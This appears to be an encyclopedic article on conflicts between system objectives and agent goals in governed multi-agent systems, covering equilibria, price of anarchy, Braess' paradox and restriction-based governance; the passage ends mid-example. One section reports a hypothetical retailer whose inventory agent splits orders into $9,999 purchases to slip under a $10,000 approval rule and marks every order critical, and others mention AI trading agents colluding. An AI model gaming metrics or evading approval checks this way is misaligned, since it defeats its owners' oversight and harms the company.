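# Conflict between system-level objectives and individual agent goals in governed multi-agent systems

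## Agents, system objectives and the means of governing

In a multi-agent system, several decision-makers share an environment and affect one another's results. Examples include drivers on a road network, firms in a market, and trading programs on an exchange. Many of these systems have a governor, such as a regulator or platform operator, that tries to steer the whole system without choosing every participant's action. The governor and the participants often want different things. Economists and computer scientists have studied for decades what a governor can do in that position.

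Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues open *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems* with the example of the stock market. High-frequency trading programs typically place the vast majority of orders there, and their owners built them to make a profit. Without regulation, they also make prices volatile and occasionally cause a flash crash, a sudden extreme fall. Regulators want to prevent these crashes while still letting investors make money with strategies they keep secret. A regulator could stabilize prices by dictating every order, but then nobody would have a reason to trade.

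Central bankers now worry about a newer version of this conflict. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI trading agents could amplify price swings if they all react the same way (Constantin, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). In November Jonathan Hall, who sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, added that such agents might collude and might threaten liquidity, the ease of finding someone to trade with (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the 105 firms that responded in full had deployed AI agents, but mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

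### Definitions

An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue its own goal. In *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle (2024) sets aside how an agent perceives, how it decides and what it is made of, so a person, a firm and a program all qualify.

A system has n agents. Agent i picks an action aᵢ from its set of available actions Aᵢ, and the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists every agent's choice. A utility function rᵢ assigns each joint action a number, which is higher the closer agent i comes to its goal. This number depends on every agent's action, so no agent can work out its best action without some idea of what the others will do.

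Write a₋ᵢ for the choices of everyone except i. Agent i's best response to a₋ᵢ is whichever action makes rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) largest. A joint action a* is a Nash equilibrium if every agent is already playing a best response to the rest:

rᵢ(a*) ≥ rᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every action aᵢ in Aᵢ.

At an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its strategy alone, so agents who reach one tend to stay there. An equilibrium need not be good for the agents or for anyone else. Some games have several equilibria, and the definition doesn't determine which one the agents will reach.

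The governor also has a scoring function, the system objective u, which gives each joint action a number. A common choice is social welfare, the sum of the agents' utilities, u(a) = r₁(a) + … + rₙ(a). But Oesterle allows any function, including one unrelated to what the agents want. For example, the operator of an exchange could score outcomes only by how stable prices are. The governor wants the agents to settle at a joint action that scores well on u, while each agent maximises its own rᵢ.

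### A market with two firms

A small market makes these definitions concrete. It is a version of a model that the French mathematician Cournot published in 1838, with numbers from Oesterle. Two firms make the same good, and each decides how much to produce without knowing the other's decision. Call the quantities q₁ and q₂. The price is 120 minus total output (and never below zero), and each unit costs 12 to make. Firm 1's profit is its quantity times its margin:

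r₁ = q₁ · (120 − q₁ − q₂ − 12) = q₁ · (108 − q₁ − q₂).

To find the best response, hold q₂ fixed and ask where r₁ stops rising as q₁ grows. The derivative is 108 − 2q₁ − q₂, and setting it to zero gives

q₁ = 54 − q₂/2.

So for every two extra units its rival produces, firm 1 does best to cut its own output by one. Firm 2 faces the same problem with the labels swapped. In equilibrium both equations hold, and because the firms are identical, q₁ = q₂ = q. This gives q = 54 − q/2, so q = 36. The price is then 120 − 72 = 48, the margin is 36, and each firm earns 36 × 36 = 1,296.

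Neither firm gains by changing its quantity alone. If firm 1 drops to 27 units while firm 2 stays at 36, the price rises to 57 and firm 1 earns 27 × 45 = 1,215. If firm 1 goes up to 45 units, the price falls to 39 and it again earns 1,215. Firms that know nothing about equilibria can still reach this one. Suppose firm 2 starts at zero and the two take turns, each choosing its most profitable quantity given the other's latest one. Firm 1 produces 54, firm 2 responds with 27, and the next quantities are 40.5, 33.75 and 37.125, each half as far from 36 as the one before.

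A governor who cares about the firms' joint profit scores this outcome at 2,592. One who acts for the buyers would prefer more output and a price closer to 12. With either objective, the firms end up at (36, 36) unless the governor intervenes.

### Why the governor cannot read or rewrite the goals

An outside observer of this market can see that each firm produces 36 units, but not that its cost is 12. In this simple case, the governor could calculate the cost from the output. A firm at its best response satisfies 120 − cost − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, so the cost must be 120 − 72 − 36 = 12. But the calculation requires the exact price formula, and it assumes that the firm cares only about profit and has finished adjusting. It also becomes unreliable once a firm learns what the governor is using its output for, because the firm then has a reason to produce a different quantity.

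Oesterle and colleagues therefore treat agents as black boxes, whose goals and strategies the governor can learn about only from their actions. This is almost literally true of software agents that belong to different companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists "cross-organisational opacity" among the conditions that make failures more likely. The term means that a company cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of the agent on the other side of a deal, and that each company does not share its logs with the other.

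Sometimes even the owner could not write the goal down. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) considers an agent that shops for a user, and notes that many users do not know exactly what they need or prefer. The user, the agent and the platform also have different objective functions, and the platform's is transaction volume and revenue. The paper expects platforms to try to reconstruct the user's situation from the agent's requests, much as the governor above tried to recover the cost from the output.

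Changing an agent's goals is harder than guessing them. A marketplace operator has no access to the weights or instructions of a customer's agent, and a regulator cannot order a firm to stop seeking profit. A governor can still act on everything between the agents and the environment.

### Four places to intervene

The two-firm market happens only once, but most systems of interest continue over time, and researchers usually describe them as a loop. At each step the environment is in a state s, which on an exchange would include open orders and recent prices. Each agent receives an observation, which may cover only part of s, and chooses an action according to its policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, possibly with randomness. The joint action a and the state s determine the next state s′, or the probabilities of each possible s′, and each agent i receives a reward rᵢ(s, a, s′).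 An agent that plans ahead maximises the sum of its rewards over many steps, usually giving later ones less weight. The governor's u can now depend on states as well as joint actions.

Oesterle identifies four points in this loop at which a governor can step in. The market examples here are illustrations.

| What the governor changes | Example in the two-firm market |
|---|---|
| What agents observe | Publish each firm's planned output, or keep it secret |
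| What agents receive as reward | Tax or subsidise each unit |
| What agents may do | Forbid output above some ceiling |
| How the environment responds | Buy up part of the output, so that the same production leads to a different price |

Oesterle considers interventions on observations and on the environment's response somewhat artificial and of little practical use, and concentrates on rewards and actions. On digital platforms, however, these interventions seem more useful than that. A shopping platform controls much of what a buyer's agent observes, because it decides which items to return. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) discusses agents of well-resourced users that keep taking all the scarce appointment slots, and suggests allocation caps or priority queues. A cap limits the agents' actions, while a priority queue changes how the environment responds to their requests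 without restricting what they can request.

Most of the research deals with rewards and actions, and the governor needs different things for each. A tax works only on agents that respond to it, and the governor has to know roughly how strongly they respond in order to set it well. Enforcing a ceiling on output does not require this knowledge, but it does require the power to make a forbidden action impossible. Oesterle and colleagues note that any platform on which software agents act by sending messages has this power, since the platform can refuse the message. A highway authority mostly lacks it. Drivers can break a speed limit, so the authority has to rely on fines, which work through the reward.

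### Ungoverned, fully controlled and governed systems

Oesterle and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system. In an ungoverned system, the agents alone decide, and any coordination has to arise among them. In a fully controlled system, the governor prescribes every action. In a governed system, which lies between these two, the governor limits or influences the agents' choices, but the agents still make them.

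When the governor works by forbidding actions, its control over an agent can be measured by the degree of restriction, which is the share of the agent's possible actions that the governor forbids. For an agent with k possible actions, this ranges from 0, when the agent is ungoverned, to (k − 1)/k, when only one action is allowed and the agent is fully controlled. With ten possible actions, the maximum is 0.9.

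Full control is the safest option for a governor who can impose it and has perfect knowledge, but a governor with wrong information can do worse by imposing it than by leaving the agents alone. In the two-firm market, a governor who wants the highest joint profit but wrongly believes that a unit costs 60 to make would order a total output of 30, because that maximises Q · (120 − Q − 60). The price would be 90, and at the true cost of 12 the firms would together earn 30 × 78 = 2,340. Left to themselves, they earn 2,592. The firms' own choices reflect what they know about their costs, and a governor who replaces those choices loses that information.

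Oesterle and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a coordination task. On larger versions of the task, governed groups outscored both ungoverned and fully controlled ones. The agents in these simulations received local feedback that the governor did not have. Oesterle gives two further reasons for limiting the governor's control: people may stop taking part in a system that leaves them little freedom, and many agents optimising in parallel can solve problems too large for one central planner.

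### From social laws to AI agents with different owners

The idea of steering agents that somebody else built predates current AI agents. Economists developed mechanism design, the study of rules and payments that lead self-interested people to a desired result. In computer science, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" for artificial agents in 1995. Later that decade, other researchers began to build electronic institutions, software environments that define what agents inside them may do.

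Dignum and Dignum (2025) argue in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that little of this has reached systems built on large language models. In their comparison of the two traditions, mechanism design is rarely applied in such systems, and norms and institutions are not modelled at all. They want to bring the older tools back, but they point out that much of the earlier work relied on agents with explicit beliefs and goals that a designer could reason about, which language models lack. In that respect, the methods that assume least about an agent's internal workings should carry over best.

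How much governing a system needs depends on who owns its agents. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the rules that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept its terms. Open environments have no central authority, and agents interact with unfamiliar agents. The conflict between system objectives and agent goals is sharpest under federated governance when a marketplace sets the terms, because a recognisable governor then oversees agents whose owners compete with one another. Reid and colleagues' examples include retailers' pricing systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors on Amazon, and automated bidding for a grid battery in South Australia.

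They spoke with a selection of companies and describe a market in mid-2026 that is more modest than the public discussion suggests. Companies have many agents but rarely connect them on purpose, and customer-facing agents mostly have narrow tasks and strict limits. Agents can still affect each other without a deliberate connection. Two pricing programs interact as soon as each reacts to the other's prices, as the two firms above did without communicating.

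*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on responsibility for AI systems, reports that platforms have also appeared for AI agents to interact with one another. An agent there may pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of others, each with its own developer and user, in which case no single person's choices explain the harm. The paper focuses instead on the platform's operator, arguing that letting agents interact without moderation is a safety design decision for which the operator owes the same duty of care as a developer who leaves out content filters.

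## Why the system objective and the agents' goals diverge

The two firms in the market above settle at 36 units each if left alone. A governor can object to that outcome on different grounds, which determine whether the agents have a reason to welcome the governor or resist it.

### Three kinds of conflict

Suppose for simplicity that each firm can make either 27 or 36 units. The table gives the two profits, with firm 1's first.

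| | Firm 2 makes 27 | Firm 2 makes 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 makes 27 | 1,458 and 1,458 | 1,215 and 1,620 |
| Firm 1 makes 36 | 1,620 and 1,215 | 1,296 and 1,296 |

Whatever firm 2 does, firm 1 earns more by making 36, and the same is true for firm 2. Both therefore make 36 and earn 1,296, although each would earn 1,458 if both made 27. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, in which every agent prefers some other outcome to the one they reach, but none can get there alone. Even if the firms understand this perfectly, Oesterle points out that to reach the better outcome they would need either a credible threat to punish cheating in later rounds or a way to bind themselves to an agreement, and a game played only once offers neither. A governor can bind them both by capping output at 27, and both firms would vote for the cap.

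Agents have no such reason to cooperate when the objective covers people or things outside the system. Oesterle mentions traffic authorities that want less noise, less wear on the roads or more toll revenue. Such an authority will still want to move drivers even if they already have the fastest routes possible. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* gives the example of a prediction market, where traders bet on future events and the operator wants prices that combine everything the traders know. If AI agents follow the early bets and ignore minority views, the prices become less informative. This works against the operator's objective, but each agent is trying only to profit from its own bets.

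A change can also raise the agents' total payoff while leaving some of them worse off. Suppose firm 2 has an older factory, so that each unit costs it 48 instead of 12. Without a governor, firm 1 makes 48 units and firm 2 makes 12, the price is 60, and they earn 2,304 and 144. Their joint profit of 2,448 would rise to 2,916 if firm 1 made 54 units and firm 2 shut down. Firm 2 will oppose this unless somebody pays it more than 144, but firm 1 could pay that out of its gain of 612 and both would still come out ahead. A governor who cannot arrange payments has to decide whose loss is acceptable, and the answer can change with circumstances. In one road network that Oesterle constructs, closing one road cuts travel time from 17 to 15 when everyone drives between one pair of places, but raises it from 25 to 26 when everyone drives between another pair.

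These conflicts can arise even when one company owns all the agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with two AI agents. One manages inventory and is scored on how often products are available when customers order them. The other manages cash and is scored on how little money is tied up in unsold goods. The inventory agent builds up three months of stock, so the cash agent delays purchase orders. The inventory agent then marks every order as critical. When the cash agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and alternates between shortages and surpluses, while both agents do well on their own metrics. The system objective is the company's profit,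 but the company never gave that goal to either agent. Companies often score departments on different targets, and agents that take over those departments' work would inherit the targets.

### The governance dilemma

Oesterle uses the term "governance dilemma" for all of these situations. A system is in one if no stable joint action achieves the best possible value of the system objective u:

u(a*) < max u(a) for every Nash equilibrium a*,

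where the maximum runs over all joint actions. Suppose that u is the sum of the agents' utilities. Then every social dilemma is also a governance dilemma, because an outcome that all agents prefer has a higher sum.

A governance dilemma can exist without a social dilemma. A monopolist in the same market makes 54 units and earns 2,916, the most that anyone can earn from these buyers. It is the only agent, so there is no social dilemma, but a governor who acts for the buyers still faces a governance dilemma. A social dilemma depends only on the agents, whereas a governance dilemma also depends on u. The same behaviour can therefore be a serious failure for one governor and ideal for another.

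### One market under several objectives

Economists measure the buyers' gain as consumer surplus, the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. At total output Q, the price is 120 − Q. The keenest buyer would have paid about 120 and so gains about Q, the last buyer gains nothing, and the gains fall evenly in between. The total gain is Q²/2, the area of a triangle with base and height Q.

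| Total output | Price | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 66 | 2,916 | 1,458 | 4,374 |
| 72 (no governor) | 48 | 2,592 | 2,592 | 5,184 |
| 108 | 12 | 0 | 5,832 | 5,832 |

A governor who serves the firms wants a total output of 54, the same output a cartel would choose. Oesterle and Sharon (2023), in *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, use this market to show that removing options can help. They count a cap of 27 units per firm as an improvement because it raises each firm's profit from 1,296 to 1,458. This is correct for their objective, the sum of the players' utilities, but their model does not include buyers as players. The cap raises the firms' combined profit by 324 and costs the buyers 1,134. Competition law forbids firms to escape their social dilemma by fixing prices because the dilemma protects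 buyers.

A governor who gives everyone's gains equal weight wants the opposite. The sum of profit and consumer surplus, Q(108 − Q) + Q²/2 = 108Q − Q²/2, rises until Q reaches 108. The price then equals the cost of production and the firms make no profit, which is their worst outcome short of a loss. A governor who cared only about buyers would raise output to 120, where the price is zero and the firms lose 1,440.

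Between these extremes, the ideal output depends on how the governor weighs the two groups. If one unit of profit counts as much as w units of consumer surplus, the best output is 108w/(2w − 1). This is 108 when w = 1 and approaches 54 as w grows. When w = 2 it is 72, so a governor who counts profit double would have no reason to change the agents' output.

"Social welfare" therefore has no definite meaning until somebody decides whose welfare counts and how much. The usual measure adds up the welfare of the agents alone. This is harmless in a model of commuters who affect only one another, but it leaves out the customers when the agents are sellers.

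### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the usual measure of how much worse a system does on a given objective because its agents act independently. It is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any arrangement could achieve. A value of 1 means that a governor with complete control could not improve on what the agents do by themselves. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), the idea that selfish behaviour is inefficient goes back at least to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it two years later.

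Pigou's example has two roads from the same start to the same destination. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of all drivers who use it. The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so nobody gains by choosing the wide one. In equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road, and the average trip lasts one hour.

If instead a share x uses the narrow road and the rest use the wide one, the average is x · x + (1 − x) · 1. This is lowest at x = 1/2, where half the drivers take half an hour, the others take an hour, and the average is 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. The inefficiency arises because one more driver on the narrow road takes x hours and adds another x hours to the other drivers' trips, but considers only their own time when choosing a road. Nobody is worse off under the better arrangement, and if the drivers took turns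 on the two roads, each would save a quarter of an hour a day on average. But on any given day, a driver whose turn it is to take the wide road could save half an hour by taking the narrow one.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the ceiling for every road network, however large or tangled, as long as each road's travel time is an affine function of its traffic, meaning that it has the form c(x) = ax + b with a and b not negative. The reason takes only a few lines. Let f be the traffic on a road in equilibrium and g its traffic in the best arrangement. In equilibrium every driver is already on a fastest route. If travel times stayed fixed at their equilibrium values, rerouting the drivers could not reduce the total, so

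Σ f · c(f) ≤ Σ g · c(f),

where the sums run over all roads. On each road, g · c(f) = g · c(g) + a · g(f − g). The product g(f − g) is largest when g is half of f, where it equals f²/4. The extra term is therefore at most af²/4, which is no more than a quarter of f · c(f). Adding up over the roads, the equilibrium total is at most the best total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Three quarters of the equilibrium total is thus no more than the best total, which gives the ratio of 4/3.

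The maximum ratio is higher when travel times rise more steeply with traffic. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives formulas that put it at about 1.63 when travel times grow with the square of traffic and 1.90 when they grow with the cube. For the fourth power, which some researchers consider a reasonable model of real roads, it is about 2.15. In *Routing Games in the Wild*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) calculate that Singapore would lose about 730,000 working hours a day if the ratio went from 4/3 to 2.15. No single number covers every case, because the maximum for power d grows roughly in proportion to d/log d, according to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017). Pigou's roads show why it rises. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, it is very fast until it is nearly full, so sending just 21% of the drivers to the wide road cuts everyone else's trip from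 an hour to about five and a half minutes, which gives a ratio of 3.5.

These ceilings are for the worst combination of network and traffic, and the inefficiency can disappear when the amount of traffic changes. In the narrow-road example, the ratio depends on the total traffic F, which was originally 1. Below F = 1/2, the equilibrium puts everyone on the narrow road, which is also the best routing, so the ratio is 1. It then rises to 4/3 at F = 1. Above that, the equilibrium puts one unit of traffic on the narrow road and the rest on the wide one, for a total cost of F, while the lowest possible total is F − 1/4. At F = 10, the ratio is about 1.03. Researchers have proved that the ratio also approaches 1 in heavy traffic for many other networks and cost functions, but not for all. *When is selfish routing bad?* gives an example of a network of parallel roads where the ratio keeps oscillating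 and stays above a fixed value greater than 1 at every level of traffic.

The price of anarchy can be low even when traffic is bad. At F = 10, nine drivers in ten take the slow road, and the ratio is close to 1 only because a perfect governor would have to send them there too. Monnot and colleagues compare this to a city with so many cars that people might as well walk. The ratio measures only what a governor could gain by rerouting the existing drivers, so it leaves out any gain from having fewer of them.

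### Estimates for real cities

Two research groups have tried to measure the ratio in actual cities, one by calculation and the other by tracking people.

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, took the main roads of Boston and Cambridge from Google Maps, which gave them 246 one-way links and 88 intersections. They assigned each link a travel time from a standard engineering formula,

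time = free-flow time · [1 + 0.2 · (traffic/capacity)¹⁰],

and estimated capacity at about 2,000 vehicles an hour per lane. Then they computed two traffic patterns for cars going from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The best pattern minimises total travel time, the sum of f · c(f) over all links. The equilibrium pattern minimises a different sum, in which the area under each link's cost curve from 0 to f replaces f · c(f). That sum has no practical meaning of its own, but it is lowest exactly when no driver can find a faster route.

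In Boston, the ratio peaked at about 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles an hour. It reached 1.24 in London, for trips between Borough and Farringdon underground stations, and 1.28 in New York, for trips from Washington Market Park to the Queens Midtown Tunnel. At the Boston peak, drivers spend 30% more time travelling than necessary, so about 23% of their travel time is wasted, not 30% as Youn and colleagues write. All three ratios are far below the ceiling of 3.5 for travel times that grow with the tenth power of traffic. Each is the highest value over a range of traffic volumes, and each calculation assumes that every car in the city travels between the same two points. Real traffic has thousands of origins and destinations, so these ratios show what can happen on a realistic street plan and are not estimates for a typical rush hour.

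In a national science project in Singapore, more than 50,000 students carried sensors that logged their position every 13 seconds. In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) divided the total duration of the students' morning trips to school by an estimate of the best possible total. Nobody knows the true optimum for a whole city, so they bracketed it with travel times from Google Directions. Google's time for heavy traffic is the best that one person could do while everyone else stays on the road, and a perfect governor could probably improve on it. Its time for light traffic leaves out most of the congestion, including some that no governor could remove.

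The resulting ratio lies between 1.11 and 1.22. It is about 1 for students who used public transport and between 1.40 and 1.94 for those who went by car, so most of the inefficiency is on the roads. But the method cannot separate the effect that Pigou described from ordinary poor route choice. If every driver took the fastest available route, the recorded times would equal Google's times for heavy traffic, and the lower figure for cars would be 1, however bad the equilibrium was. The 1.40 must therefore come from something else, such as drivers who do not know the fastest route or prefer another one, or errors in the data. Other findings also suggest that some students did not take the fastest route. Among students from the same neighbourhood who left for the same school at about the same time by the same means of transport, those who were not the fastest took a median of 4 minutes and 40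 seconds longer than the one who was. Yet 94% of those who kept to one means of transport took the same route every day, which suggests that their routes were habitual but not quite in equilibrium.

In *Routing Games in the Wild*, the same researchers added a measure that captures delay from congestion. They divided students' actual travel times by the times they would have needed on an otherwise empty network. For 15,875 students, the ratio was 1.34.

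Agents that learn by trial and error may also do better than the equilibrium suggests. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites experiments in which self-interested learning programs chose routes on a small network that theorists use as a worst case. Their travel times were significantly shorter than those of perfectly rational drivers. A governor who relies on the theoretical ratio could therefore overestimate the gain from intervening.

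### Who chooses the objective

All these figures take total travel time as the objective, and a different objective can reverse the conclusion. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) reviews work that judges a network by its longest trip instead. By that measure, the gap can grow without limit even when travel times rise linearly with traffic, although it disappears in Pigou's example because someone's trip takes a full hour however the drivers are divided between the routes. *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) compares the worst congestion that can occur under uncertain demand when drivers choose their own routes with the worst that can occur when a planner minimises total travel time. The drivers' own choices sometimes lead to less congestion, so the ratio of the first to the second can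 fall below 1, which the price of anarchy never does.

Even a governor who only wants to add up the agents' utilities has to choose how to scale each one. Multiplying one agent's utility function by ten changes no best response and no equilibrium, but it changes the sum. In the market with two identical firms, any split of 54 units gives the same joint profit, so a governor who adds the profits is indifferent between 27 each and 54 from one firm. If the governor multiplies firm 1's profit by even 1.01, the unique best outcome is for firm 1 to make all 54 units and firm 2 to close. Profits at least have a common unit, whereas drivers' utilities have none, because an hour's delay affects a surgeon on call and a tourist very differently, and the drivers' choices alone do not reveal how to compare these effects.

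The way utilities are compared across groups affects practical decisions such as setting road tolls. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) calculates how inefficient traffic is at a range of tolls per kilometre, under different assumptions about how the utilities of user groups can be compared. It uses a simplified road network of Zurich with 525 road segments and 14,178 trips from a simulation of one day. The toll at which inefficiency is highest depends on the assumption. A city that wants to set an efficient toll must therefore first decide how to compare its residents' utilities, which it cannot determine from traffic data.

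A plain sum also ignores how the total is distributed. Oesterle compares a junction where a hundred cars wait five seconds each with one where a single car waits 500 seconds and the others drive straight through. The total wait is the same at both. A governor who objects to the second junction can subtract a penalty for inequality from u, but then has to choose its size.

One way to avoid comparing utilities is to ask agents only for their rankings. This runs into a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule turns the agents' rankings, whatever they are, into a single consistent ranking for the group. Arrow asked for three more things:

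- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two.
- No agent's preferences always prevail regardless of what the others want.

No rule satisfies all of these conditions. Majority voting fails because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three drivers rank a toll, a road closure and no change. The first ranks them toll, closure, no change; the second ranks them closure, no change, toll; and the third ranks them no change, toll, closure. Two of the three then prefer the toll to the closure, two prefer the closure to no change, and two prefer no change to the toll.

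The theorem covers only rules that must work for all possible rankings, and in many systems the rankings have more structure. For total outputs between 54 and 108 in the two-firm market, every firm prefers less and every buyer prefers more, so majority voting gives a clear answer. But the answer is 54 if two firms and one buyer vote and 108 if two firms and three buyers vote, so it still depends on who gets a vote. A rule can also avoid the theorem's result by using information about how strongly agents feel, but this requires their utilities to be comparable, which is the same difficulty that arises with sums.

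The operator of a private platform can avoid having to combine the agents' preferences by announcing its own objective, such as stable prices or high revenue, and letting the agents decide whether to join. If an agent can leave easily, its staying suggests that it does at least as well there as elsewhere. The agents' ability to leave also limits which objectives the operator can pursue. An exchange that pushed the two firms to an output of 108 would leave them with no profit, and they would move to any competing exchange that offered them some.

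The reply works only if agents know the objective and have somewhere else to go, and it covers only those who take part. Both firms would gladly stay on a platform that capped them at 27 units each, so their staying doesn't show that the cap is fair to the buyers. The reply also doesn't help a road authority, because most of its drivers have no other roads to use. A public body like this must get its right to set an objective from law and elections.

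## How removing options changes what agents do

A governor can steer agents by removing some of their options, even when the agents hide their goals. The agents still pursue the same goals, but with fewer actions available they may settle at a different equilibrium. It is hard to guess which removals will leave them better off. Removing an option that every agent uses can benefit them all, while they can all end up worse off if the governor removes an option that none of them uses.

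### The restricted game

In a game where every agent has the same set of actions A, a restriction is a subset R of permitted actions. In the restricted game, agents choose only from R, and the utilities of the remaining joint actions stay the same. An equilibrium is now a joint action from which no agent gains by switching alone to another action in R.

A restricted game can have several equilibria, and the governor cannot choose among them. Oesterle and Sharon therefore judge a restriction by its worst-equilibrium value,

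S(R) = min u(a) over all Nash equilibria a of the restricted game.

Without a governor, the value is S(A), and the governor looks for a restriction R with S(R) > S(A). This standard is cautious because a restriction is scored by its worst equilibrium, even if it leads to a good outcome nine times out of ten.

If a restriction R permits every action in an equilibrium a* of the original game, a* is still an equilibrium under R. No agent gains by switching from a* to any other action in A, and R contains only actions from A, so no agent gains by switching within R either. If a* was one of the worst equilibria, S(R) is therefore at most S(A). To raise the worst-equilibrium value, a restriction must remove at least one action from each of the current worst equilibria.

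A restriction also cannot raise the best achievable value of u, because every joint action in the restricted game was already available in the original one. At most, it can bring the agents closer to an outcome they could have reached together without it.

Breaking the worst equilibria is necessary but not sufficient, because agents don't necessarily move to the nearest permitted action. A new equilibrium can appear anywhere, and sometimes there is none in which each agent sticks to one action. Suppose two players can choose rock, paper, scissors or a fourth action that beats all three. Both choose the fourth. If the governor forbids it, the game becomes rock-paper-scissors, where at least one player can always do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random.

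### Braess' paradox

The best-known example of a helpful restriction comes from road traffic. As *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox* (2015) recounts, Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can slow traffic down, so closing a road can speed it up.

One unit of traffic travels from a start to a destination through a northern or a southern junction. Travel times are in hours, and x is the amount of traffic on each road.

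| Road | Travel time |
|---|---|
| Start to northern junction | x |
| Northern junction to destination | 1 |
| Start to southern junction | 1 |
| Southern junction to destination | x |
| Link from northern to southern junction | 0 |

With the link closed, half the drivers go north and half go south. Each trip takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 hours.

With the link open, drivers can take the first road to the northern junction, cross to the southern one, and take the last road from there. The first and last roads each take at most an hour, and each replaces a road that always takes an hour. The link route is never slower than the other two, so everyone takes it. Both roads now carry all the traffic, and the trip takes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 hours. A driver who goes back to the northern route also needs 1 + 1 = 2 hours.

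Closing the link removes the action that every driver uses in the only equilibrium, as the first fact requires. It doesn't improve the best achievable outcome. If a share z of the drivers take the link route and the rest divide evenly between the other two, the average trip takes 3/2 + z²/2 hours. The average is lowest at z = 0, so a governor with complete control would leave the link empty even if it were open. Closing the link cuts the equilibrium average from 2 hours to 3/2. The ratio of these times is 4/3, the ceiling that Roughgarden and Tardos proved for travel times of the form ax + b, so no network with such travel times can gain proportionally more from a closure.

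The benefit depends on how much traffic there is. The same calculation for other amounts gives the following trip times.

| Traffic | Link open | Link closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3/2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

In light traffic the link is a useful shortcut, and closing it makes every trip longer. Above 2 units of traffic nobody uses the link, so closing it changes nothing. Verbree and Cherukuri (2023), in *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand*, prove that part of this pattern holds for all networks with one start, one destination and travel times of the form ax + b. In these networks, any set of routes that causes the paradox at some level of traffic shortens trips at some lower level. A permanent closure that helps at rush hour will therefore make trips longer at some lower level of traffic, if traffic ever falls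 that low.

Theorists disagree more about whether Braess' paradox is as common on real roads as in models than about whether it can happen. *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network* (2012) cites two results suggesting it is common. Steinberg and Zangwill found it about as likely to occur as not, and Valiant and Roughgarden proved that almost all large random networks of a certain kind contain roads whose removal would speed up traffic at a suitable traffic level. Both results depend on favourable assumptions. Verbree and Cherukuri note that Steinberg and Zangwill's result requires drivers to keep using all their old routes after the closure. Oesterle had to search through random networks and traffic levels to find a case where closing a single road helped, and that closure saved about 3% of travel time in the simulation.

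People in the laboratory do tend to use a link that theory predicts will raise everyone's cost. In an experiment by Rapoport and colleagues (2009), 18 participants chose routes 40 times in a network like Braess's. Theory predicts that without the link, nine participants will take each route and each will incur a cost of 300. With the link, it predicts that all 18 will use it and each will incur a cost of 360. When the link was open, an average of 14.8 participants used it.

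*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) repeated the experiment with 18 copies of GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and varied only how the prompt described earlier rounds. On average, 17.7 of the 18 agents took the link when each saw a summary of its own choices and of how much it could have saved by choosing differently. The average was only 4.7 when each saw a full transcript with its own payoffs and everyone's choices.

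Agents given full transcripts did worse on the closed network than theory suggests. They tended to crowd onto the same road, and in a typical round only about 15% of them took the emptier one, which gives an average cost of about 344 instead of the predicted 300. Among agents given summaries, about 40% took the emptier road, which gives about 304. Closing the link therefore achieves the predicted improvement only if the agents can spread themselves over the remaining roads.

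### Removing the wrong action

A small game from Oesterle shows how much the choice of action matters. Two agents each choose a, b or c, and the governor wants the highest total utility. Each cell of the payoff table gives agent 1's utility first.

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1: b | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1: c | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

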